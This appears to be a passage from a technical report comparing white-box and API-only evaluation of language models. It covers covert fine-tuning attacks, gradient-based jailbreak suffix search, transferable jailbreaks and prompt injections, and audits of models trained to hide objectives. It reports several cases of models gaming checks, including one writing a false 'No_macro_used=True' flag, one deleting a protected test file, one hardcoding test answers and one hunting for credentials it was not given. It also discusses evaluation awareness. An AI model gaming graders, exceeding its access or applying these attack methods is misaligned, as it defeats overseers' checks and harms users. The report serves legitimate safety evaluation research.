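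The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in this way through OpenAI's public interface, and OpenAI's screening didn't stop them. The resulting model correctly answered 60 of 61 new multiple-choice questions about making explosives, although each reply looked harmless. The team then built two stricter monitors, one for policy violations and one for anything suspicious. With both running, one version of the attack still got 97% of the answers. Two older attacks that used codes or ciphers got 34% and 16%, because their messages looked odd.

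Banning harmful text from the training data didn't stop the attack. A version trained only on ordinary general-knowledge questions still got 97% of the explosives answers, though only 69% on a second set of questions about stealing copyrighted material.

Davies and colleagues don't consider this the most practical way to misuse a model. Each choice among four options conveys very little information, so an attacker seeking written instructions would have to extract them a piece at a time. They outlined a way to do this but didn't test it. The attacker would also need either a set of similar questions with known answers or training on harmless questions that carries over.

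Searching many examples for patterns might expose the code if each answer always came with the same reply. But the researchers found that a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, could learn nine different replies for each answer with little loss of accuracy, which would make such patterns harder to find. Customers could also hide the suspicious examples in a large amount of ordinary data.

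## What weights and activations add

A tester who fine-tunes a model studies a changed copy of it. With access to activations and gradients, the tester can examine the original model as it runs, or alter its computation for a single answer without changing its weights.

### The main operations

Gradients help testers search for inputs. Suppose a red team wants the shop's assistant to open its answer with a particular harmful sentence $y$. The team adds 20 arbitrary tokens to a question to make the prompt $x$, and measures the loss

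$$L(x)=-\ln P(y\mid x)$$

which falls as the sentence becomes more likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about two million ways to replace one of the 20, and trying them all would take two million runs. The gradient lets the team estimate every replacement at once. If $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the lists of numbers that represent the old and new tokens, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at that position, the swap changes the loss by roughly

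$$\Delta L\approx (e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})\cdot g$$

The team then tests the few hundred swaps that look best, keeps the most successful one and repeats. It has to test them because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and swapping a token is a large change.

A probe reads one concept from the activations. The tester records the activation $h$ at some layer for prompts that involve the concept and for matched prompts that don't, then finds a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

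$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

high for one group and low for the other. A simple way to choose $w$ is to subtract one group's average activation from the other's. The probe learns whatever separates the groups, which may not be the intended concept. If every prompt in one group contains the word "test" and no prompt in the other does, the probe may detect only the word. It would then miss a model that recognised a test from other clues. In UK AISI's sandbagging game, the probes reacted to an honest model's double negatives.

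A probe can only look for a concept that the tester has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts without a list. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is one direction in the dictionary, called a feature, and $f_i$ is its strength. Training penalises the strengths so that most are zero for any given token. A person or another model reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and gives it a name, such as "security bypass". The name is an interpretation, and the dictionary may have no feature for the concept that matters.

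Steering can show whether a direction affects behaviour or only accompanies it. If adding the direction for "security bypass" makes the model try more bypasses, the direction probably helps cause them. But steering too strongly disrupts the model's output. When Anthropic steered Mythos Preview, it limited its vectors to about a tenth of the typical size of an activation, because stronger ones produced a noticeable number of garbled or odd answers.

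A newer method turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The activation verbaliser (AV) describes an activation in words, and the activation reconstructor (AR) tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error

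$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\rVert^2$$

so the description has to carry information about the activation. The descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read them for general themes and give more weight to a claim that recurs over several tokens.

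### Which of them need the weight file

An evaluator could use all of these methods without holding a copy of the weights, provided the developer built an interface for them.

| Method | What the evaluator must be able to do | Through a remote interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Get gradients for chosen inputs and a target answer | Yes, if the developer runs the extra computation |
| Probe | Read activations, or have a probe trained on labelled prompts | Yes, and the activations can stay on the developer's machines |
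| SAE | Use the developer's SAE, or train one on a very large number of activations | Easy with an existing SAE, cumbersome without one |
| Steering | Add a vector while the model runs | Yes |
| Activation verbaliser | Train two copies of the model, then query one of them | Queries only, unless the developer runs the training |

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, likewise argue that an evaluator with access to single layers could use SAEs and steering vectors. Methods that trace how components work together need broader access. Tlaie and Farrell count hidden activations as grey-box access, so their "grey-box" evaluator could do much of what this report calls white-box work.

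An evaluator who holds the weights mainly gains the freedom to try methods that the interface's designers never thought of and to run tests that the developer can't watch. But the evaluator also has to supply the computers. Training a verbaliser and reconstructor for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

### The hidden-objectives audit

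*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025), is the closest thing to a direct comparison of access levels. They trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

The model's objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, whether or not users wanted it. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with this objective, describe the training. It began with invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing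 so.

Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used SAEs, prompting attacks and searches of the data. The fourth team, which had only API access and no training data, did not find the objective.

The teams differed in both their access to the model and their access to the data, so this result can't be attributed to white-box access alone. To separate the effects, the researchers would also have needed a team with the data and an ordinary API account, and another with the weights but no data.

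| | Without training data | With training data |
|---|---|---|
| API access | One team, which failed | No team |
| Weights | No team | Three teams, which all succeeded |

The data alone could explain a lot, because someone who searched it for "reward model" would find documents that describe the biases in plain English. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also matter.

Later experiments with AI agents as auditors help supply the missing results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in earlier work, such agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The first kind of SAE may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way of searching the data.

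Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained both an SAE and a verbaliser on generic text only. Agents with the verbaliser could find the root cause without access to the target's training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of its activations that called this a known reward-model bias. The SAE did not reliably help, whether or not agents had the data. Agents that could search the first-stage training data did well without seeing the model's internals, and the verbaliser did not improve their results.

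So either the data or the internals can be enough, and the 2025 audit doesn't show which of them the losing team needed more. The verbaliser helped agents connect a strange habit to its cause, but it didn't help them find significantly more strange habits. A red team that only wants a list of harmful behaviours would have gained little from it.

I would be cautious about the verbaliser's success. Its inventors ran the test, and they changed the earlier scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from internals because they thought the old rules undervalued it. The results also depended heavily on the choice of layer. When they read activations from two-thirds of the way through the model instead of just before the middle, the descriptions named individual biases but no longer mentioned reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have had no obvious reason to prefer one layer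 to the other.

### Where internal tools helped in AuditBench

*AuditBench* tests more tools on more models. Its researchers, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are easy to see. Others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests when the subject is policy, appear only in certain conversations.

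Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. For half the models, this training also penalised confessions directly, which made those models better at hiding their behaviour.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It wrote 25,000 tokens of investigation and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

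Five of the tools used internals: a sparse autoencoder (SAE), two kinds of steering, a method that decodes the model's intermediate predictions, and an "activation oracle", which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. On average, these five tools helped with only one of the four groups of models.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the internal tools |
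|---|---|---|
| From documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| From example conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| From documents | Stronger | 3.5 percentage points worse |
| From example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 percentage points worse |

Some gains were much larger than the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone discussed a specific law. The agent identified this in one run out of 16 by conversation alone, in eight with the SAE and in 14 with the activation oracle. The SAE had shown features for AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the agent a subject to ask about. But the agent succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that didn't use the model's internals.

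Another model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. No tool that used the model's internals helped the agent find this. The agent found it in 15 of 16 runs when it could make the model write the user's next message, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

The best tools overall had a second model generate many varied prompts for the agent. One of them gave the target plain text to continue, without chat formatting, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another wrote the first words of the target's answer and reached 51.6%. *AuditBench* classes these as black-box tools because they use only text. But an ordinary chat interface adds the formatting automatically and may not let users start the model's answer. These results therefore required permissions that many customers of closed models lack, though a developer could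 grant them without revealing activations.

The internal tools could also mislead the agent. Steering models towards honesty cut its success to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they weren't guilty of and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases the agent had good evidence but didn't understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The SAE picked out features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A stronger agent or a skilled person might have used the same evidence better.

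The researchers also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Narrow training changes a small part of a model's representations in ways that researchers can read, whereas a tendency that developed throughout training might be more spread out. If so, the internal tools would look better here than in a real audit. Nobody knows which of the four groups most resembles a frontier model with a naturally occurring problem, so the gain in one group is weak evidence of a gain in practice.

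### What activations showed in real models

Anthropic has also looked for problems that nobody planted. While training Mythos Preview, it used SAE features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour to choose which transcripts to examine. It flagged a transcript when one of these features was stronger than in 99% of a comparison set, had a Claude model sort the flagged transcripts, and had people read the worst. In one of those transcripts, the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria.

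Internals can suggest why a model did something odd. In another case, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used them anyway and put the variable "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The model wrote nothing about a grader, but the verbaliser described the variable as a trick to get past an automatic check. A careful reader could have found the false label in the script, but the activations added a probable motive. Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts of a grader had caused the behaviour.

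Internal evidence sometimes points to a more innocent explanation than the model's behaviour does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using a rigged tool. The right answer was 491, the tool returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. From the outside, this could be deliberate concealment. The verbaliser's output suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only as the model wrote its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method that traces the influence of SAE features supported the finding that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool.

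Failing to find a concept in a model's activations is much weaker evidence than finding one. Mythos Preview once deleted a test file it had instructions not to modify. On about a tenth of the transcript's tokens, the verbaliser described thoughts about how a grader would react, but no SAE feature showed these thoughts. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suspected its SAE was too small to have learned the concept. An evaluator who had only the SAE would have seen signs of rule-breaking but nothing about a grader.

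### Evaluation awareness the model does not state

Anthropic calls evaluation awareness "verbalised" if the model's answer or reasoning explicitly mentions being in an evaluation, and "latent" if white-box methods suggest that the model thinks it is in one. It calls awareness that is latent but not verbalised "unverbalised".

To measure Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested, Anthropic used transcripts of its automated audits, in which another model plays out scenarios designed to bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic removed scenarios that told Mythos Preview about a test. It then ran the verbaliser on the colon after the word "Assistant", just before each reply, where the model often stores information about what it will write. A grader checked the verbaliser's descriptions for signs of this awareness.

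The grader found no awareness of either kind in 83.0% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%. Apollo Research reports that 6.5% were unverbalised and 0.8% verbalised. The remaining 0.3% is probably turns in which both methods detected awareness. In one example, a user of a fictional credit union hinted subtly at suicidal thoughts. The model offered crisis resources and reasoned about the user as a real person in distress, while the verbaliser described an AI safety test.

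An outsider who read the full reasoning traces would therefore have missed most of the awareness the verbaliser reported. How much of it was real is uncertain, because nobody can check what a model believes. As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its employees' ordinary coding sessions and found latent awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%. If the verbaliser raised false alarms equally often in the audits, only about one in 25 of the unverbalised cases would be false. But Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more common in tense, high-stakes conversations. If the rate there were 3%, nearly half the cases would be false.

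A second method gave only partial support. Anthropic trained a probe on pairs of prompts that described the same situation, but only one prompt in each pair included a statement that it was a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Because of that difference in the prompts, it may have learned to detect the mention of a test more than the model's suspicion of being tested.

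Apollo Research also cites a higher figure from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who found that descriptions of activations showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time when the model had never mentioned it. They ran all their evaluation-awareness tests on Opus 4.6, an older model than Mythos Preview, with essentially the same verbaliser. Apollo's post gives the 16% figure directly after the Mythos Preview figures, so readers could wrongly conclude that a better method had found more awareness in the same model.

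Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also counted by transcript rather than by turn. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and called the whole transcript aware if any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of being tested. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by accident. Their results therefore can't be compared with a percentage of turns. They say the measure is useful for comparing one test with another, not for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test.

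The measure worked fairly well for relative comparisons. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. In real use, it flagged only 2 of 50 coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried.

The verbaliser could also miss awareness that the model had put in writing. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and the testers watch whether it blackmails the engineer. The verbaliser detected test awareness less often than the model wrote that it might be in a test. The 50 sampled tokens usually fell outside the short passage where the model said so, and even tokens next to that passage gave no sign of the awareness.

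### Suppressing the awareness

If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, suppressing the suspicion should make it behave worse. Anthropic tried this on an early version of Mythos Preview with three steering vectors, each made from matched sets of prompts. The vectors represented recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when watched. As a control, Anthropic steered with vectors made from irrelevant pairs, such as a train that arrived and a train that left.

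Suppressing the three vectors reduced the model's mentions of being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model increased most. Following harmful system prompts and deceiving users increased less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

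The tests of Opus 4.6 had given a similar result, and Anthropic offered two explanations, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The first is that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than tests suggest. The second is that the model may recognise bad intentions partly by noticing that a story looks contrived. In that case it would be just as wary of real criminals, and the steering would have removed a useful defence. thezvi thinks it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right. One way would be to replay customers' real attempts at misuse with and without the steering. If the steering made the model more compliant there too, that would support the second explanation.

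The size of the effect is also uncertain. Anthropic couldn't steer more strongly without damaging the model's answers, so some awareness may have survived. According to thezvi, steering Opus 4.6 made it say less about being tested, but on some measures had little effect on its unverbalised awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later re-examined nine of those evaluations. In six, they found almost no verbalised or unverbalised awareness to suppress. In the other three, both fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

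Steering towards a concept doesn't always produce more of the related behaviour. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. When Anthropic weakened a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model stopped searching and did the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model then called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and a sense that it is wrong. An evaluator who had tried only one direction could easily have misjudged what the feature does.

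### Who has used these tools on closed models

Most of this evidence about closed frontier models comes from the company that makes them. Anthropic trained the verbalisers, chose the scenarios and wrote the instructions for the graders. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 again includes white-box analyses, in a chapter on how reliable the alignment assessment is. Anthropic says it ran most of the card's evaluations itself.

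Outside evaluators have had far less opportunity. Apollo Research wrote in May 2026 that, under the voluntary arrangements of the time, reading the reasoning trace was still a primary way for evaluators to detect evaluation awareness, and that they could do this only when developers made the trace available. Apollo also asked for activations because it considered the trace alone insufficient.

Some results would be hard to check even partly from outside. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt showing that even numbers earned a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. They report that the original behaviour depends on small details of the set-up and doesn't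 seem to appear through the public API.

Outsiders can practise on open models, for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained verbalisers and the code to make more. A verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so using one on a whole agent transcript becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. For longer transcripts, an evaluator has to decide in advance which parts to examine.

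## Whether flaws found only through weights or activations matter for API models

Some flaws that testers find with white-box access can be triggered by ordinary inputs. If a red team uses gradients to find a string of characters that makes a shop's AI assistant explain how to make a toxic gas, any customer who learns the string can type it. The team can check whether the string works for customers by pasting it into the public interface.

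The harder cases are those in which testers steered the model, deleted some of its weights or trained it further, and the altered version did something harmful that the original had never done in any test. API customers usually can't make those changes, so the finding matters only if it can lead to harm some other way. Outsiders might find an input with the same effect, or an attack developed on an open model might also work on this one. Someone might obtain the weights, or customers might be able to fine-tune the model. The model might also behave that way in ordinary use.

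### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether tampering with a model shows how well it would resist new input attacks. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, unlearn hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added one published model, for 65 models in total.

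They attacked each model in 11 ways, five of which changed only the input. The other six were tampering attacks. Two altered the model's internal representations, one deleted the 15% of weights that seemed least important, and three fine-tuned the model, one on harmless encyclopaedia text and two on biology papers. Each attack had to work for any question, so a higher score meant that the model had recovered knowledge, not that the attack had forced particular answers.

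Most of the milder kinds of tampering helped predict how vulnerable a model was to input attacks. Models whose biology scores rose more when the researchers altered activations, deleted weights or fine-tuned on harmless text tended to be more vulnerable. Combining tampering and input tests improved predictions only modestly over input tests alone. In a statistical model with four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case vulnerability was 0.77 when all the predictors were input attacks and 0.83 when some were tampering attacks.

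Fine-tuning on biology papers was more useful as an upper bound on how much input attacks could raise the score. The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks raised the score at least as much as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI then contributed an input attack that most of the researchers hadn't seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

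Let $A$ be the score that the best possible input attack would reach. The best attack anyone has tried gives a lower bound $L$, since the best possible attack can't do worse. If fine-tuning reaches a score $T$ that input attacks never exceed, then

$$L\le A\le T$$

$T$ is meant as a conservative upper bound, so that any error overstates the danger, but nobody has proved the right-hand side of this inequality. It is a pattern that Che and colleagues observed in 65 relatives of one small model, and it failed for 5 of them against the UK AISI attack. The 65 models came mostly from eight training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests.

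### When the bound is too loose

A bound can hold and still be of little use. These are scores on the biology test, where guessing gets about 25%, for the original model and the best checkpoint from five of the eight methods:

| Model | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (diverts the model's internal states on the topic) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
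| ELM (trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the topic) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU (disrupts activations on hazardous text) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise (pushes activations on hazardous text towards noise) | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| TAR (trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Suppose a developer will release a model through an API only if no customer could raise its score above 50%. For representation rerouting, the highest score a customer could reach is between 28% and 66%, so the developer can't tell whether to release it. Of the models in the table, only TAR has an upper bound below 50%, but its training left it struggling to write fluently. The upper bound also doesn't show some differences that matter to an API developer. The best input attack raised ELM's score by 14 points and representation rerouting's by 2, while tampering raised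 both by at least 40.

The bound is even less useful for refusals. A little fine-tuning makes almost any model comply with harmful requests, so the upper bound on compliance will usually be close to 100%, however hard the model is to jailbreak.

Access to the weights is more useful for judging a model's abilities. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss couldn't complete any of the larger simulated network attacks without hints, so a customer who jailbroke the released version would be very unlikely to do better. Charnock and colleagues recommend using helpful-only models to estimate the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities.

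For the strongest models, this limit on ability may be fairly close to what an attacker would get. Jailbreaks used to make models noticeably less capable, so tests on a helpful-only model could overstate the attacker's gain. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. A white-box or helpful-only test can therefore give a fairly accurate estimate of how much harm a jailbreak could do, but not of how hard the jailbreak would be to find.

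Che and colleagues' results also may not carry over to other tests. Success at recovering knowledge on their biology test did little to predict performance on a different biology test from UK AISI. In a smaller experiment on refusals, fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

Where white-box attacks predict vulnerability, a test that takes less compute may do so too. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) attacked 33 small open models with up to 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. They then checked how well quick tests predicted the results, including a white-box attack on the numbers that represent the input tokens and a test that made the harmful requests without any attack. With 50 or more requests, the test without an attack was better at ranking the models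 from weakest to strongest. But these plain requests rarely succeeded, and the white-box attack was better for estimating how often each model would fail.

*Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025) argues that resistance to tampering should be a priority for closed models as well as open ones. The evidence supports using tampering to find the worst a model could do. It gives much weaker support for rejecting a model that only tampering has broken, because tampering broke every model in the main study that could still write fluently.

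### Attacks carried over from open models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that attacks developed with an open model's gradients could also work on closed models. They optimised strings of text on small open models and added them to 388 harmful requests. At least one string worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on PaLM 2, 47.9% on Claude 1 and 46.9% on GPT-4. Without the strings, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% and the others with under 2%. On Claude 2, the strings worked for only 2.1% of the requests.

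A year later, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea with images on more than 40 open models that accept both pictures and text. An image optimised on one model, or on eight at once, jailbroke every model it was optimised on and almost no others. It transferred only between very similar models. When two models had the same starting point and overlapping training data, an image optimised on one raised harmfulness scores on the other from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was optimised on. An image optimised on eight very similar models together worked almost perfectly on a ninth. The researchers don't claim that better image attacks are impossible.

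These models are now several generations old, and 2023-style strings seem to work less well on newer ones. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports an improved version that succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were still low.

Attacks also seem to transfer less well to some closed models than to others. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks transferred from an open Qwen model succeeded least often on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, more often on Gemini models, and 60.6% of the time on Qwen3.5-9B, a newer open model.

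How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the model it was developed on. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) replayed prompt injections from a public competition. None of the attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) compared two open models and also found that attacks from the better-defended one transferred more successfully. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) similarly reports that simulated-conversation attacks developed on stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, but that the largest open model was much less vulnerable to attacks developed on the others. If this pattern holds generally, publishing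 a well-defended open model gives attackers a better model for developing attacks.

Similarity between models also helps attacks transfer, though perhaps not every kind of attack. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 380 pairings of 20 open models and found no highly similar pair with weak transfer. But *Snare* (2026) reports that optimised strings stopped working completely after light fine-tuning of the model they came from. Those strings probably exploit details that even light training disturbs.

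Attacks can transfer unevenly even between one company's models. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes attacks on an agent's stored memory that researchers developed on GPT-5-mini and replayed on GPT-5. On GPT-5, the attacks succeeded 70% of the time with one kind of memory and never with another, although both kinds had been highly vulnerable on GPT-5-mini.

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that prompt injections from an attacker model trained against GPT-5.6 Terra worked on the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol 2.9% of the time on the first attempt and 7.3% within ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 25% of the time. The observed 7.3% suggests that a few tasks were vulnerable and most were not, so repeating the attack would help an attacker little. But a weak attack can be a useful starting point for further training. The attacker model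 began with a similar success rate on Terra, 6.1% within ten attempts, and further training against Terra raised this to 45.0%.

*APort Vault* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for the narrow task of getting an AI agent to send a payment it shouldn't. Of 2,809 attacks replayed on 14 models, 83 worked on at least one model in the ordinary test conditions, and none worked on more than five.

Attack images still work unreliably on API models. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) used altered images to make shopping agents ignore price limits. Images made with one open model worked on GPT-4o 13% to 16% of the time, and those made with several worked 41% to 45% of the time. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) reports an average success rate of 8.7% at best for images meant to push five GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 models towards a chosen wrong answer. Neither study tested jailbreaks, so they don't overturn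 the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues.

Attacks developed on open models can transfer to closed ones, which weakens the assumption that outside attackers have only the interface. But transfer is a poor argument for giving testers a closed model's weights, because a red team with an ordinary account can try the same attacks.

### What steering shows about ordinary use

If a model misbehaves under steering, it may also misbehave in normal use, or the steering alone may be the cause. Mishra and colleagues proved that almost no steered state exactly matches one that a prompt can produce, but they left open whether prompts can produce close matches. Zhu and Zhu (2026) show in *One Token Can Be Enough* that steering and prompting can have the same effect on one step of the computation.

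That step is attention, which lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a later one. An attention head, one of many small units that do this, gives each earlier token $j$ a weight $a_j$ and averages their values $v_j$:

$$o=\frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Adding a token $p$ to the end of a prompt adds $a_pv_p$ to the top of the fraction and $a_p$ to the bottom. Steering adds no token, but it can change the weight and value of the existing last token $n$ to $a'$ and $v'$. The head's output is the same either way if

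$$a'=a_n+a_p,\qquad v'=\frac{a_nv_n+a_pv_p}{a_n+a_p}$$

The steered token then has the same effect as the old and new tokens combined. If the old token has a weight of 1 and the new one would have a weight of 3, the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value three-quarters of the way from the old token's value to the new one's. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable steering vector exists as long as steering can change the token's weight without changing its value.

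The proof covers one layer and holds the rest of the context fixed. The match between the vector and the prompt becomes less accurate as the model's state moves away from the one used to build the vector, and is generally harder to achieve with more tokens. Zhu and Zhu also start with a prompt and find a vector that imitates it. A red team needs the reverse, because it has a vector that suppresses refusals and wants to know whether any prompt would do the same.

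Experiments don't settle this either. Mishra and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction in seven small open models, and all seven then complied with at least 91% of harmful requests. A simple input attack worked 77% to nearly 100% of the time on six of them and never on the seventh. The success of steering therefore didn't show which models a customer could jailbreak with that input attack.

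### Controls for steering experiments

One control is to add random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. If a model complies with 90% of harmful requests when testers suppress its refusal direction, but with only 3% when they add a random vector, the refusal direction has a specific effect. If random vectors instead produce 60% compliance, the steering may simply be damaging the model.

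A random vector may disturb a model less than a steering vector of the same length, though. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that behaviour changes abruptly along a few directions in the activations, and that typical steering vectors have 1% to 5% of their squared length along those directions. If ten of a model's 4,096 directions were this sensitive, a random vector would have only about 0.24% of its squared length along them, and could look harmless just because it had missed them.

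Testers should therefore also use vectors made in the usual way from irrelevant concepts, as Anthropic did with trains arriving or leaving. But a concept that looks irrelevant may still affect refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%. The size of such effects was related to how much the vector overlapped with the refusal direction.

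Testers can remove that overlap. If $r$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and $v$ is the steering vector, they can use

$$v_\perp=v-(v\cdot r)\,r$$

and repeat the experiment. This would be a useful check on Anthropic's steering of Mythos Preview. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness, cooperation with misuse rose most, which is also what would happen if the vectors had partly suppressed refusals. If the effect survived the removal of the overlap, that explanation would be much less likely.

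*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same steering vector had the intended effect on some inputs and a weak or opposite effect on others. Averages can hide these differences, so testers should report results for different kinds of input separately.

The most direct way to check whether steered behaviour reflects ordinary use is to measure, without steering, how strongly the refusal direction appears in real conversations and whether the model complies more often when that direction is weak. If it does, the steered behaviour is reasonable evidence about ordinary use, provided the steering stays within the range that real conversations produce. Testers learn little about what customers will see from steering far beyond that range.

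Steering is much better evidence of what information a model has learned. A single steering vector can't contain accurate instructions for making a toxic gas, so if the steered model writes them, the information was almost certainly already in its weights.

### One model, every route

In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the model that resisted the simple attack was a version of Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training. It complied with none of 572 harmful requests, with or without the attack, but complied with 91% of them when the researchers suppressed its refusal direction. A developer could offer a model like this through an API and keep its weights private.

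An outsider might find an input that has the same effect. The clean results put an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate for similar plain requests, but they are almost no evidence about attacks designed for this model. The steering result adds little evidence, because the weaker models failed in the same way. Experience with other defences is more informative. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, attackers who adapted their methods beat most of the 12 defences, so the developer should expect a skilled attacker to succeed. The next step is to hire red teamers to attack the model through the API for several weeks.

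How well attacks transfer to an API model depends on which other models are public. If the developer built the API model from an open one, as in this case, attackers can develop their attacks on the open model. Strings optimised on the open model might fail against the API model, as they did in the *Snare* experiments, but conversational attacks might still work. If no closely related model is public, the risk is lower. In either case, the red team can run attacks developed on several open models against the API model and measure the success rate.

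If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, the 91% figure applies almost directly, because anyone who has the weights can steer the model too. Fine-tuning would probably also work. Che and colleagues included what appears to be the same model in their refusal experiment, where tampering broke all the safety-trained models.

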